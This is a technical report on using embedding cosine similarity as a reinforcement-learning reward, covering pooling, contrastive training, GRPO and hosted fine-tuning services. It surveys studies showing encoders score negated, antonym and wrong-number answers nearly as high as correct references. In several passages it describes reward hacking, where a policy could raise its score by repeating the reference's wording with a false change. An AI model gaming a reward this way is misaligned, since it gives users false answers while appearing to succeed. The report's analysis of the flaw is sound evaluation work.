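# Embedding cosine similarity as a reward and its blindness to negation and factual errors

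## How similarity to a reference answer becomes a reward

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes answers. A program called the grader gives each answer a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. An embedding reward measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, which a customer or dataset supplies as correct. A second model, the encoder, turns each of the two texts into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

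Embedding similarity is attractive as a reward because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and no simple program recognises them all. But embeddings reflect topic and wording far more strongly than whether the answer is true.

A small example makes the problem concrete. Copernicus is a fictional company in OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, which is OpenAI's name for this kind of training as a paid service. Under the company's invented security policy, deleted content has to be gone within 30 days. Suppose a customer asks how soon that happens, and consider three texts:

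- Reference answer: "Copernicus will remove deleted content from its system within 30 days."
- Correct paraphrase: "Anything you erase disappears from their servers thirty days later at the latest."
- False near-copy: "Copernicus will not remove deleted content from its system within 30 days."

In this report, a near-copy is a text that repeats the reference's wording except for one error that makes it false. Changing 30 to 90 in the reference would produce another near-copy. A grader should give the paraphrase full marks, or close to it, and the near-copy none. A vague answer such as "Copernicus removes deleted content fairly soon" should score somewhere in between, since it is incomplete but not misleading.

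OpenAI's guide contains a grading prompt for a language model judge that uses the same ordering, which is a reasonable standard for any other grader. Its worked examples concern whether Copernicus complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A reworded but complete answer gets 1.0, a correct answer that omits the compliance documents gets 0.75, and "Copernicus does not follow GDPR standards" gets 0.0.

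### From two texts to one number

Computing the reward begins with a tokenizer, which splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The encoder then processes the whole sequence and produces one vector per token, h₁ to hₙ. These vectors depend on context, so negation affects them. For example, the vector for "remove" changes when "not" comes before it.

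A twelve-token sentence yields twelve vectors and a page yields several hundred, and there is no obvious way to measure an angle between collections of different sizes. Pooling solves this by reducing each collection to a single vector. A common method, mean pooling, takes the average:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Other encoders keep only the vector at a special opening token or at the last token, and are trained to gather the text's meaning there. Either way, an encoder's output vector is the same size for every text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, produces 3,072 numbers by default, whether the input is one sentence or several pages.

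The comparison itself is school geometry. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, the vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1, since one is just a longer version of the other, while (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. Real encoders rarely use the whole scale, because their embeddings crowd together and even unrelated texts tend to score well above zero.

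Writing E for the encoder, y for the policy's answer and y* for the reference answer, the embedding reward is

r(y) = cos(E(y), E(y*))

The formula includes neither the question nor any source of facts, such as the security policy, so the grader's only information about the truth comes from the reference answer. Swapping y and y* also leaves the result unchanged, even though correctness depends on which answer implies the other. If the reference is true, an answer that follows from it is also true, but an answer that implies the reference may add false claims, and a single angle cannot distinguish the two cases.

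### What the encoder learned to separate

The meaning of a small angle depends on how the encoder was trained. The standard method is contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, or a headline and its article. They rarely have to collect non-matching texts, because each training step processes a batch of pairs, and the texts in the other pairs can serve as non-matches, called in-batch negatives, for any given pair.

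For a batch of N pairs (a₁, b₁) to (a_N, b_N), the basic loss for pair i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

The denominator sums over all N candidates in the batch, b₁ to b_N, including the true partner. The fraction is therefore the probability that a softmax (the usual way of turning scores into probabilities) gives to the true partner. The loss is small when this probability is near 1. The temperature τ, typically well below 1, sets how sharply differences in cosine change the probability.

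An encoder needs little information to make this loss small. In a random batch, the deletion question might appear alongside a lasagne recipe, a report on a football match and a page about mortgage rates. An encoder that records only that a text is about data retention at a software company can already match the question to the right text. It doesn't need to record whether the retention statement is affirmative or negative, or whether it mentions 30 days or 90, because no other text in the batch is about data retention.

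An example with illustrative but realistic numbers shows how weak the remaining pressure is. Suppose a batch has 1,024 pairs, the temperature is 0.05, and the true partner has a cosine of 0.8 while every other text has a cosine of 0.2. Relative to the true partner, each negative then contributes exp(−0.6/0.05), or about six millionths, to the denominator. All 1,023 together contribute about 0.006, so the loss is also about 0.006 and can barely fall further.

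If the same batch contains one false near-copy, and the encoder gives it the same score of 0.8 as the true partner, the loss jumps to about 0.70, more than a hundred times its previous value. Nearly all of the resulting correction goes toward separating these two texts. Random sampling rarely produces such a batch, so some developers deliberately add similar but non-matching texts, known as hard negatives.

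This argument has limits, because a larger batch will contain several texts on the same subject, so the encoder gains something by recording finer distinctions than the broad topic. Most encoders also start from a language model that has already learned a good deal about negation and numbers, and contrastive training need not erase it. The loss implies only that training with random negatives puts heavy weight on topic and very little on the details that make a near-copy false. How much of that detail the embeddings keep has to be measured.

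### From the number to a changed model

In its guide, OpenAI describes a training loop in which the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and applies policy-gradient updates, which make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI does not name its algorithm there. The best-known public algorithm that works this way is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

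GRPO works on groups. For one question the policy writes G answers, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes each token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The original algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from the starting model, but the reward affects the update only through the advantage.

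Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards were instead 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the advantages would be the same. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the update.

Embedding cosine scores tend to fall in a narrow band, which does no harm here because dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads them out. But the same division also magnifies meaningless differences. If four answers are equally correct and their scores differ by a hundredth because one happens to repeat the reference's phrasing, the algorithm pushes toward that phrasing as hard as it would push toward a real improvement. The order of the answers within a group and the relative gaps between their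 scores therefore matter much more than the absolute level of the scores, which is what people tend to look at when they judge a similarity measure.

During a training job, OpenAI's platform saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and keeps the three with the highest average reward on a separate set of validation questions. The same grader computes that average, so if it gives higher scores to near-copies of the reference answer, this bias will affect the policy's training and also help determine which checkpoints are kept.

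Microsoft, which sells a similar service through Azure, advises customers in *Reinforcement fine-tuning* to compare the rewards on training and validation data, because a large divergence can be a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. This comparison can expose a policy that has merely memorised its training questions, but not a trick that works on every question, because both rewards would then rise together. OpenAI's advice to inspect the finished model's answers on a representative set of prompts is more useful here, provided whoever reads them knows the right answers.

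### Why people choose this reward

Older methods compare an answer with a reference by counting shared words or characters, which can score a false answer above a correct one. ROUGE-1, a standard metric, measures single-word overlap. Of the three Copernicus texts, the false near-copy scores 0.96 because it contains all eleven words of the reference plus one more. The correct paraphrase scores 0.17 because it shares only "from" and "days" with the reference. A policy trained on this reward would learn to avoid the paraphrase.

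Softer string matching has the same defect. OpenAI (2025) published a worked example on medical questions that presents an exact-match grader alongside a more lenient one, built on token_set_ratio from the text-matching library RapidFuzz. This function compares the sets of words in two texts and returns the maximum score whenever one set contains the other, so the near-copy with the added "not" would receive a perfect score.

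Embeddings address half of this. An encoder trained on many pairs of differently worded texts can place "erase" near "remove" and "servers" near "system", so the paraphrase gets much of the credit it deserves. The near-copy may still get credit it doesn't deserve. This is easy to miss because people trying out a new grader naturally test it on good answers in different words and on answers that are plainly off the subject, and an embedding reward usually looks sensible on both.

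Another reason to use an embedding reward is that it usually costs less than a language model judge. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with eight answers each and five passes through the data, requires 40,000 grades. With an embedding reward, each grade takes one run of the encoder, which is usually far smaller than the policy, and the trainer can compute the embeddings of the reference answers once and store them. A language model judge has to read the grading instructions every time and often writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring functions on its platform, the sample judge can use up to 32,768 tokens for a single grade. Grading can become a significant part of the bill, and Microsoft counts it towards the $5,000 at which its service automatically pauses a job.

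Judges' scores also vary from one run to the next. Microsoft calls judges flexible but nondeterministic and recommends code graders to customers who need the same score every time. A fixed encoder gives the same text almost exactly the same score each time, which makes a training run easier to reproduce and debug, even if the score is wrong.

The most important advantage of cosine similarity as a reward is probably that it gives partial credit. Suppose the reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. A policy that answers in whole sentences will almost never reproduce the reference word for word, so every answer in a group typically scores 0, which is also the group mean, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Cosine similarity nearly always scores some answers above others, so nearly every group yields an update. OpenAI advises customers to "produce a smooth score, not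 a pass/fail stamp" because gradual changes help the optimizer find which changes matter. This advice is sound when a slightly better score means a slightly better answer. That condition fails for near-copies of the reference, where changing one word can make a correct answer worthless, but a score that varies smoothly with the wording need not drop much.

### Where hosted services allow it

Anyone who runs the training on their own or rented machines can use an embedding reward. Open-source libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL accept an ordinary Python function as the reward, and that function can load an encoder. It is less clear whether this is possible on hosted services, where a company runs the training for a customer, and the companies' own documents are not entirely consistent.

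In its guide to graders, OpenAI describes a text-similarity grader with eleven metrics. One of them, cosine, compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference using text-embedding-3-large. OpenAI marks this metric "Only available for evals". Evals are tests that measure a model without changing it, so a customer could apparently use cosine similarity to assess a policy but not to train one.

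However, *Create fine-tuning job*, OpenAI's reference page for the request that starts a job, lists cosine as a permitted metric for a reinforcement fine-tuning grader, with no restriction. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning adds to the confusion by saying that training uses the same set of graders as evals.

Microsoft's documents show the same discrepancy. Microsoft's guide lists ten text-similarity metrics and omits cosine, but *Run a grader*, the reference page for trying out a grader on a sample answer, includes it. The grader types on that page all have the prefix "OpenAI", which suggests that Microsoft took the definitions from OpenAI's specification. The most likely explanation for both discrepancies is that evals and training share one definition of the text-similarity grader. The narrower statements in the guides would then describe what the services accept for training,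 though only a test job could confirm this.

A customer cannot get around the restriction by writing the grader in code. Both companies offer a Python grader, which runs a function that the customer supplies, but the function has no network access and so cannot call an encoder elsewhere. The packages that OpenAI installs include scikit-learn and NLTK, which can build vectors from word counts, but no library for running a neural encoder. The customer cannot upload an encoder either, because the code is limited to 256 kilobytes and the weights of even a small encoder take up tens of megabytes. The customer could compute the reference embeddings in advance and put them in extra fields of the training data, which the grader can read, but the policy's answers are generated during training and would still need to be embedded.

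The only way to score answers with an encoder at Microsoft is through its endpoint grader, which sends the policy's answer to a remote address and receives a score. The customer could run the encoder at that address. Microsoft offers this grader only as a private preview and has not published its interface. Amazon's Bedrock service, which added reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025, lets customers write the reward as a function on AWS Lambda, Amazon's system for running small programs on demand. That function can call an encoder over the network.

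The question is nearly historical at OpenAI, because the company is closing both its evals platform and self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the schedule up to the summer of 2026, but one date has since changed. In mid-November, OpenAI still said new fine-tuning jobs would end on 6 January 2027. It has since brought that cutoff forward to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist based on the vendors' own pages as of 26 November.

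| Date | Change at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| 7 May 2026 | No new fine-tuning jobs for organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | No new jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini, including its fine-tuned versions |
| 31 October 2026 | Existing evals become read-only |
| 30 November 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the evals platform and its graders |
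| 15 December 2026 | No new self-serve fine-tuning jobs for anyone (previously 6 January 2027) |

For reinforcement learning, the October date probably mattered more than the December one. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, and by mid-November that model was no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected once the model's shutdown date had passed. Unless OpenAI added a replacement, customers who could still open a fine-tuning job had no model left to train this way. If OpenAI kept to the November date, it also shut down the evals platform, the only place where its guide had offered the cosine grader. Microsoft sets its own dates for the models on Azure, and lists GPT-5 beside o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, in private preview.

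## Why a negated answer scores close to the original

Adding "not" to the Copernicus reference answer reverses its meaning but moves its embedding only a short way, and cosine similarity makes that short move look smaller still. If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

and so, writing d for the distance,

cos(a, b) = 1 − d²/2

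Rescaling an embedding doesn't change its angle to any other, so the relation holds for every encoder once the embeddings are scaled to length 1. The drop in cosine is proportional to the square of the distance, so small shifts barely lower it. A shift of 0.1 lowers the cosine by only 0.005, a shift of 0.31 by about 0.05, and a shift of 0.55 by about 0.15.

### How far "not" moves an embedding

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far "not" shifts a text embedding in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP embeds images and text with separate encoders and scores a match by the cosine between the two embeddings. The researchers embedded the names of everyday objects with and without "not" in front. The difference between the two embeddings was about 0.31 of an embedding's length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, or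 an angle of roughly 18 degrees.

Negation also shifted the embeddings of different objects in similar directions. The differences (such as "not cat" minus "cat" and "not dog" minus "dog") had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would average about 0. This shared direction reflected the meaning of negation. When the researchers ranked images only by their position along it, an image without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

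The full cosine score made almost no use of this. Searches for "a dog" and "no dog" returned images in nearly the same order, and across objects the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.94. For queries of the form "no X", an image without the object outscored an image with it only about 11% of the time. CLIP would have been correct 12% of the time if it had ignored the word "no", since it ranked images correctly 88% of the time when the query just named the object.

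Alshehri and colleagues then split each text embedding into the part that the object's own embedding accounts for and a remainder, which must hold any trace of the negation. Multiplying the remainder by larger and larger factors raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%. The embedding already contained the information, but too weakly to affect the ranking, which they call "encoded but not executed".

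Queries such as "neither umbrella nor person" were an exception. For these, ranking by the remainder alone was right only 17% of the time, apparently because the remainder encoded that the two objects were relevant but not that they should be absent. Amplifying it cannot help with such queries.

CLIP compares images with prompts of a few words, so the 0.31 figure does not apply to sentence encoders, but there are signs of the same pattern in text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used SONAR, a sentence encoder with a decoder that turns embeddings back into sentences. They embedded one sentence that called a restaurant's food terrible and another that called it excellent. The decoder returned both almost word for word, with the right adjective in each. Two sentences are little evidence, but the decoder had only the embedding to work from, so each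 embedding must have contained the sentence's judgment of the food.

The weakness therefore lies largely in how cosine similarity uses the embedding. For unit-length embeddings, the formula at the start of this section can be expanded entry by entry:

1 − cos(a, b) = ½ [ (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … ]

Cosine similarity treats every direction in the embedding space equally. A change of topic, a change of style and a reversal of meaning each lower the score by half the square of the distance they move the embedding. To reward truth, a move along the negation direction would have to lower the score far more than a move of the same length along a direction that records formality. Cao, whose measurements follow, proposes re-weighting the entries of the embedding for this reason.

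### Negation against honest rewording

A cosine of 0.95 for a false near-copy would do little harm if correct answers scored 0.99, but they usually score lower because putting an answer in different words changes much more of the text than negating it does. Suppose that rewording the Copernicus answer moves its embedding by 0.55, that negating it moves the embedding by 0.31, and that the two shifts are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add. These numbers are illustrative but reproduce the pattern researchers have measured.

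| Answer | Shift from rewording | Shift from negation | Cosine with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False near-copy | 0 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.55 | 0 | 0.85 |
| False answer in new words | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Between the two reworded answers, the true one wins. The false near-copy beats both.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how often this happens using the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Cao sorted the pairs into five bands by human rating and automatically generated a negation of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then checked whether the encoder placed the first sentence closer to its benchmark partner or to its own negation.

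In the band with the lowest human ratings, the negation scored higher 99.27% of the time. In the fourth band, where people had judged the sentences fairly close in meaning, it scored higher 51.57% of the time, so an encoder did no better than chance. In the highest band, it still scored higher about 23% of the time. That last figure is a little uncertain because Cao's text attributes the corresponding success rate, 77.25%, to the training split of STS-B, but a table lists the same number as an average for the test split.

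The 99.27% in the lowest band is the most striking of these results but probably the least damaging, because the partner there is often about something else. Most people would agree that "Copernicus will not remove deleted content" is more similar to the reference answer than a sentence about a football match is, and a search engine would be right to rank it higher. A grader should give both texts no credit, so their order matters less. The top band matters much more because the partner there is a sentence that people considered close to equivalent. The negation still scores higher about one time in four, which is a serious fault in a reward.

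Sentences score higher on the human rating scale if they share a topic. On the STS scale, 5 means that two sentences are equivalent, 3 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, 1 that they are not equivalent but concern the same topic, and 0 that they are completely dissimilar. The scale has no score for contradiction. A rater comparing the Copernicus reference with its negation could defend a 1 because the sentences are not equivalent, a 2 because they share details, or a 3 because exactly one important thing differs. Nothing in the instructions would lead the rater to score the pair below two unrelated sentences.

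Developers commonly use STS-B to tune encoders or to choose between them, so an encoder that gives contradictions fairly high scores is consistent with what they measured. An embedding reward uses similarity in meaning, as STS-B defines it, to measure whether an answer is true if the reference is true, which is a different property.

Cao generated negations automatically, so some of the edited sentences may not have contradicted the originals. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) checked this more strictly. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. They then ran a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and kept only the edited sentences it labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two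 people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the dataset.

Li and colleagues ran 29 encoders on triplets made up of a sentence, a negated version and a paraphrase. In one triplet, the original sentence is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it". The negated version changes "need" to "don't need", while the paraphrase recommends finding someone similar to Warren to handle it. Across encoders, the negated version scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 29.17% of cases.

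Li and colleagues drew their sentences from two collections, which roughly show how much wording matters. In PAWS, a set of paraphrases that reuse most of each other's words, the average word-overlap similarity between paraphrases was 0.9. In the other collection, where ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, it was 0.4. They scored each encoder by combining two measures of how well it ranked paraphrases above edited sentences, with 1 as a perfect score. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 got 0.90 on PAWS and 0.69 on the ChatGPT paraphrases. The best encoder overall, sentence-t5-large, got 0.95 and 0.80, and distiluse-base-v2 got 0.95 and 0.44. The collections differ in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But nearly every encoder did much worse when the true sentence used new words, as it does when a policy answers correctly in its own words.

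A high rank on a general leaderboard is only weak evidence that an encoder will do well on this test. The correlation between the encoders' rankings here and on MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings, was only 0.54. cde-small-v1, which had the best MTEB rank of the 29 models tested, came around twentieth.

The problem predates current encoders. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of encoder on 1.7 million medical articles and compared three small groups of sentence pairs: 11 that experts had rated highly similar, 13 that contained a negation and 7 that contained an antonym. For all six encoders they report, the contradictory pairs had a higher average cosine than the similar ones. With sent2vec, for example, the similar pairs averaged 0.71, the negated pairs 0.97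 and the antonym pairs 0.98. The researchers considered the groups too small for a significance test, and the encoders are now outdated, so the result is mainly useful as evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one architecture or training method.

### When the amount of rewording is the same

All of these comparisons set a lightly edited false statement against a true one that is usually reworded more heavily. That is often the right way to judge a grader, but it makes encoders look less sensitive to negation than they are.

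Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined this with token Jaccard, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The Copernicus reference scores 11/12, or 0.92, against its negated near-copy and 2/22, or 0.09, against the correct paraphrase. In Frias's own test sentences, reversals averaged about 0.72 and faithful rewrites about 0.06. People negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but restate it by replacing most of the words, so any natural collection of examples will mix up the effect of negation with the effect of word overlap.

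Frias wrote variants of 20 sentences, some reversing the meaning and some preserving it, with high and low word overlap for each kind, and tested them on nine configurations of seven encoders. Reversals that stayed close to the original wording moved the embedding less than freely worded restatements in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But when he matched the word overlap, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

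With the overlap held at about 0.72, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other encoders' scores varied widely. One configuration of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, averaged over high and low overlap, scored only 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other.

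The exact values are imprecise because each cell has only ten pairs, all written by one author. For bge's best result, an AUROC of 0.90, the confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Even so, the finding agrees with what Alshehri and colleagues saw in CLIP and with the last two rows of the table above. A good encoder encodes the reversal in meaning, and cosine similarity often reflects it unless the texts also differ in ways that affect the score more, as differences in wording usually do.

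How serious the flaw is therefore depends on which answers a grader has to compare. If a policy writes eight answers that all differ from the reference to about the same degree, a strong encoder may rank the true ones higher more often than not. If one false answer repeats the reference's wording and the true ones don't, the false answer will probably score highest. None of these studies trained a policy; they scored fixed pairs of texts. Their results measure how often the wrong text scores higher in those pairs, but don't show what kinds of answers a policy would learn to write if trained on the score.

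The choice of encoder can also change the score substantially. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, compares three encoders on short clinical phrases. "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" had a cosine of 0.56 with one encoder and 0.97 with another. For "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. For unit-length embeddings, cosines of 0.56 and 0.97 correspond to distances of 0.94 and 0.24, so adding "No" to the diabetes phrase moved one encoder's embedding almost four times as far as the other's.

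The results for these phrases, and for the sentences that Frias and Li and colleagues used, come from encoders that anyone can download. They don't directly cover commercial encoders available only over a network, such as the one behind OpenAI's cosine grader. The downloadable encoders vary so much that it would be unwise to guess a commercial encoder's behaviour from theirs. Measuring that behaviour takes a few dozen reference answers, each with a paraphrase and a negated copy.

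### Antonyms and double negatives

Replacing a word with its opposite creates a false near-copy just as well as adding "not" does, and seems to be slightly harder for encoders to detect. In Li and colleagues' triplets, the antonym version scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 30.96% of cases, compared with 29.17% for the negated version. In the older biomedical test, antonym pairs had a higher average cosine than negated pairs for five of the six encoders and the same average for the sixth.

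In one of Frias's pairs, the original instruction is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the altered one begins with "Administer" instead. The same nomic encoder that did so poorly on his matched pairs gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

The usual explanation is that language models learn a word's meaning largely from the words around it, and opposites appear in similar contexts. For example, "withhold" and "administer" both appear with "drugs" in writing about the same trials and patients. Blagec and colleagues explain their antonym results this way. The explanation fits older models well, since they learned from little except which words occur together. Newer encoders read the whole sentence in order, so it probably explains less of their behavior, though the failure rates suggest that it still explains some.

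The wording of the negation also matters. Alshehri and colleagues compared four phrasings in CLIP by measuring how well the remainder described earlier ranked images without the object above images with it. "Not a X" scored 0.65, "without a X" 0.59, "lacking a X" 0.55, and "no X" 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A grader could therefore penalise one false wording somewhat but miss another that means the same thing.

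Double negatives create the opposite risk, that a correct answer loses points. "Copernicus will not fail to remove deleted content within 30 days" is true if the reference is true. It gets full credit only if the shift from "not" cancels the shift from "fail to", and the geometry doesn't guarantee this. If the shifts are roughly perpendicular, they add up, and the true sentence is further from the reference than a sentence with a single negation. This is a deduction from the formula, and direct measurements are harder to find.

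Alshehri and colleagues tested whether logically equivalent captions receive equal scores, and found that ordinary CLIP-style models gave them different scores 84% to 100% of the time. That rate combines double negation with other equivalences, such as swapping the order in "A and B". They also counted any gap above 0.001 as a failure, a limit so strict that almost any rewording would exceed it. Cao used a more demanding test called SemAntoNeg, whose correct answers pair a negation with an antonym.

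### Why longer answers hide a single "not"

Kersting and colleagues give an example from American government regulations, a 44-word sentence stating that additional funding may be available for a grant programme for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available", which only makes the sentence sound more confident, gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available", which reverses the meaning, gave a higher cosine of 0.98.

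Adding "not", the harmful edit, moved the embedding a distance of 0.20, while adding "very well", the harmless one, moved it 0.28. The distance was larger for the edit that added more words. The researchers chose this single pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

With mean pooling, a negated answer should score closer to the original as the text gets longer. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all n tokens. Inserting "not" adds one vector and alters some of the others, mainly those of nearby words. If the total change to the vectors stays about the same regardless of length, the change in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The drop in cosine similarity depends on the square of that change, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

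Suppose that "not" moves the embedding of a 12-token answer by 0.31. The effect in longer answers would then be as follows.

| Length of answer | Shift caused by "not" | Cosine with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 tokens | 0.31 | 0.952 |
| 60 tokens | 0.062 | 0.998 |
| 240 tokens | 0.016 | 0.9999 |

The penalty for a correct paraphrase does not shrink as the answer gets longer. Someone who rewords a 240-token answer changes nearly every sentence, so the number of altered vectors grows with the length of the text and the average shifts about as far as it does in a short answer. A short correct paraphrase might lose 0.15 and a long one about the same, while the penalty for one false "not" falls from 0.05 to roughly 0.0001. An incidental choice of synonym elsewhere in the answer would outweigh a penalty that small.

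This calculation is derived from assumptions that real encoders break in several ways. Attention, which lets tokens influence each other's vectors, can carry the effect of "not" far beyond its neighbours, so the total change may grow with the length of the text. Some encoders use the vector of one special token instead of averaging, and these could in principle give a crucial word as much weight on the third page of a document as in a short sentence.

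*Semantic Shift*, a 2026 paper on retrieval, finds that pooling blurs an embedding more as the sentences in a text become more diverse. In its experiments across several encoders, a measure of that diversity predicted how much retrieval worsened, but length alone did not. The paper doesn't test negation, but it suggests that a long answer on several subjects could behave quite differently from an equally long one on a single point.

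The short medical phrases also suggest that length is not the whole explanation. "No history of diabetes" has only four words, so there is little other text to dilute the "no", yet one encoder gave it a cosine of 0.97 with its opposite. That is close to the 0.98 that SONAR gave to a negated sentence eleven times as long.

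## Wrong numbers and swapped names

Changing 30 days to 90 in the Copernicus reference answer makes it as false as adding "not" does. But negation adds a word with its own meaning, whereas a wrong number replaces one word with another of the same kind, leaving an ordinary sentence that might well appear in another company's policy. "Within 30 days" and "within 90 days" appear in the same kinds of documents, surrounded by the same words. So do Paris and Madrid, or the names of two rival firms. As with antonyms, these shared contexts tend to bring the words close together in the embedding space.

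A wrong number also can't be identified without the reference. "90" is an error if the reference has 30, but it would be correct if the reference had 90, so a direction for "wrong number" in an embedding space makes little sense. Negation can have a direction. In CLIP, "not" moved the embeddings of different objects in similar directions, and researchers could amplify that shift.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct short factual answers, changed only the key fact in each, and compared the two versions using the encoder sentence-t5-large. A typical pair would be "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid". The mean cosine similarity was 0.91, even though the two answers in each pair contradicted each other. Sentence-t5-large ranked first among the 29 encoders that Li and colleagues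 tested, so the high similarity is not due to a weak encoder.

This is the closest available measurement to what an embedding reward does, because it compares two answers to the same question, one of which is correct. As Hoche and colleagues point out, the encoder isn't given the question, so in the Paris example the five words that restate it count toward the similarity, as does the city. The mean alone doesn't show how often a wrong answer would score higher than a correct one, because that also depends on how correct answers with different wording score.

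### How a tokenizer handles 2% and 20%

A further problem with numbers arises during tokenization, before the encoder runs. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose market share grew by 2% or by 20%. If the tokenizer's vocabulary contains both "2" and "20", their index numbers don't show that one quantity is ten times the other. The encoder has to learn this from the contexts in which the tokens appear, and those contexts are much alike.

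Other tokenizers split numbers into digits. The wrong text, with "20" instead of "2", then has every token of the correct one plus a "0". The encoder must infer from the order of the digits that the zero changes the size of the number. Longer numbers may split in awkward places. Deng and colleagues describe "1,100" splitting into "1", "," and "100", which leaves no single token for the quantity. *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that search systems treat numbers and units like any other text.

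### A test of numeracy

Deng and colleagues built a set of 1,000 synthetic financial questions to test how well encoders distinguish right numbers from wrong ones. From a collection of real financial industry questions, they kept 545 that compared a quantity with a single threshold. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote reversed versions, such as changing "above 200" to "below 200". It then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer might be "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the wrong one "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder passes if the question's embedding has a higher cosine similarity with the right answer than with the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

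The 13 encoders averaged 51.9% on the original questions, which used whole numbers from 1 to 999. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so most encoders were indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers also rewrote the numbers in 17 other formats, some of which were noticeably easier, and the average across all formats was 54%.

| Number format | Example | Average of 13 encoders | Best encoder |
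| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole numbers, 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% | 53.7% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% | 53.8% (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Tenths below 1 | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% (NV-Embed-v2) |
| Percentages | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |

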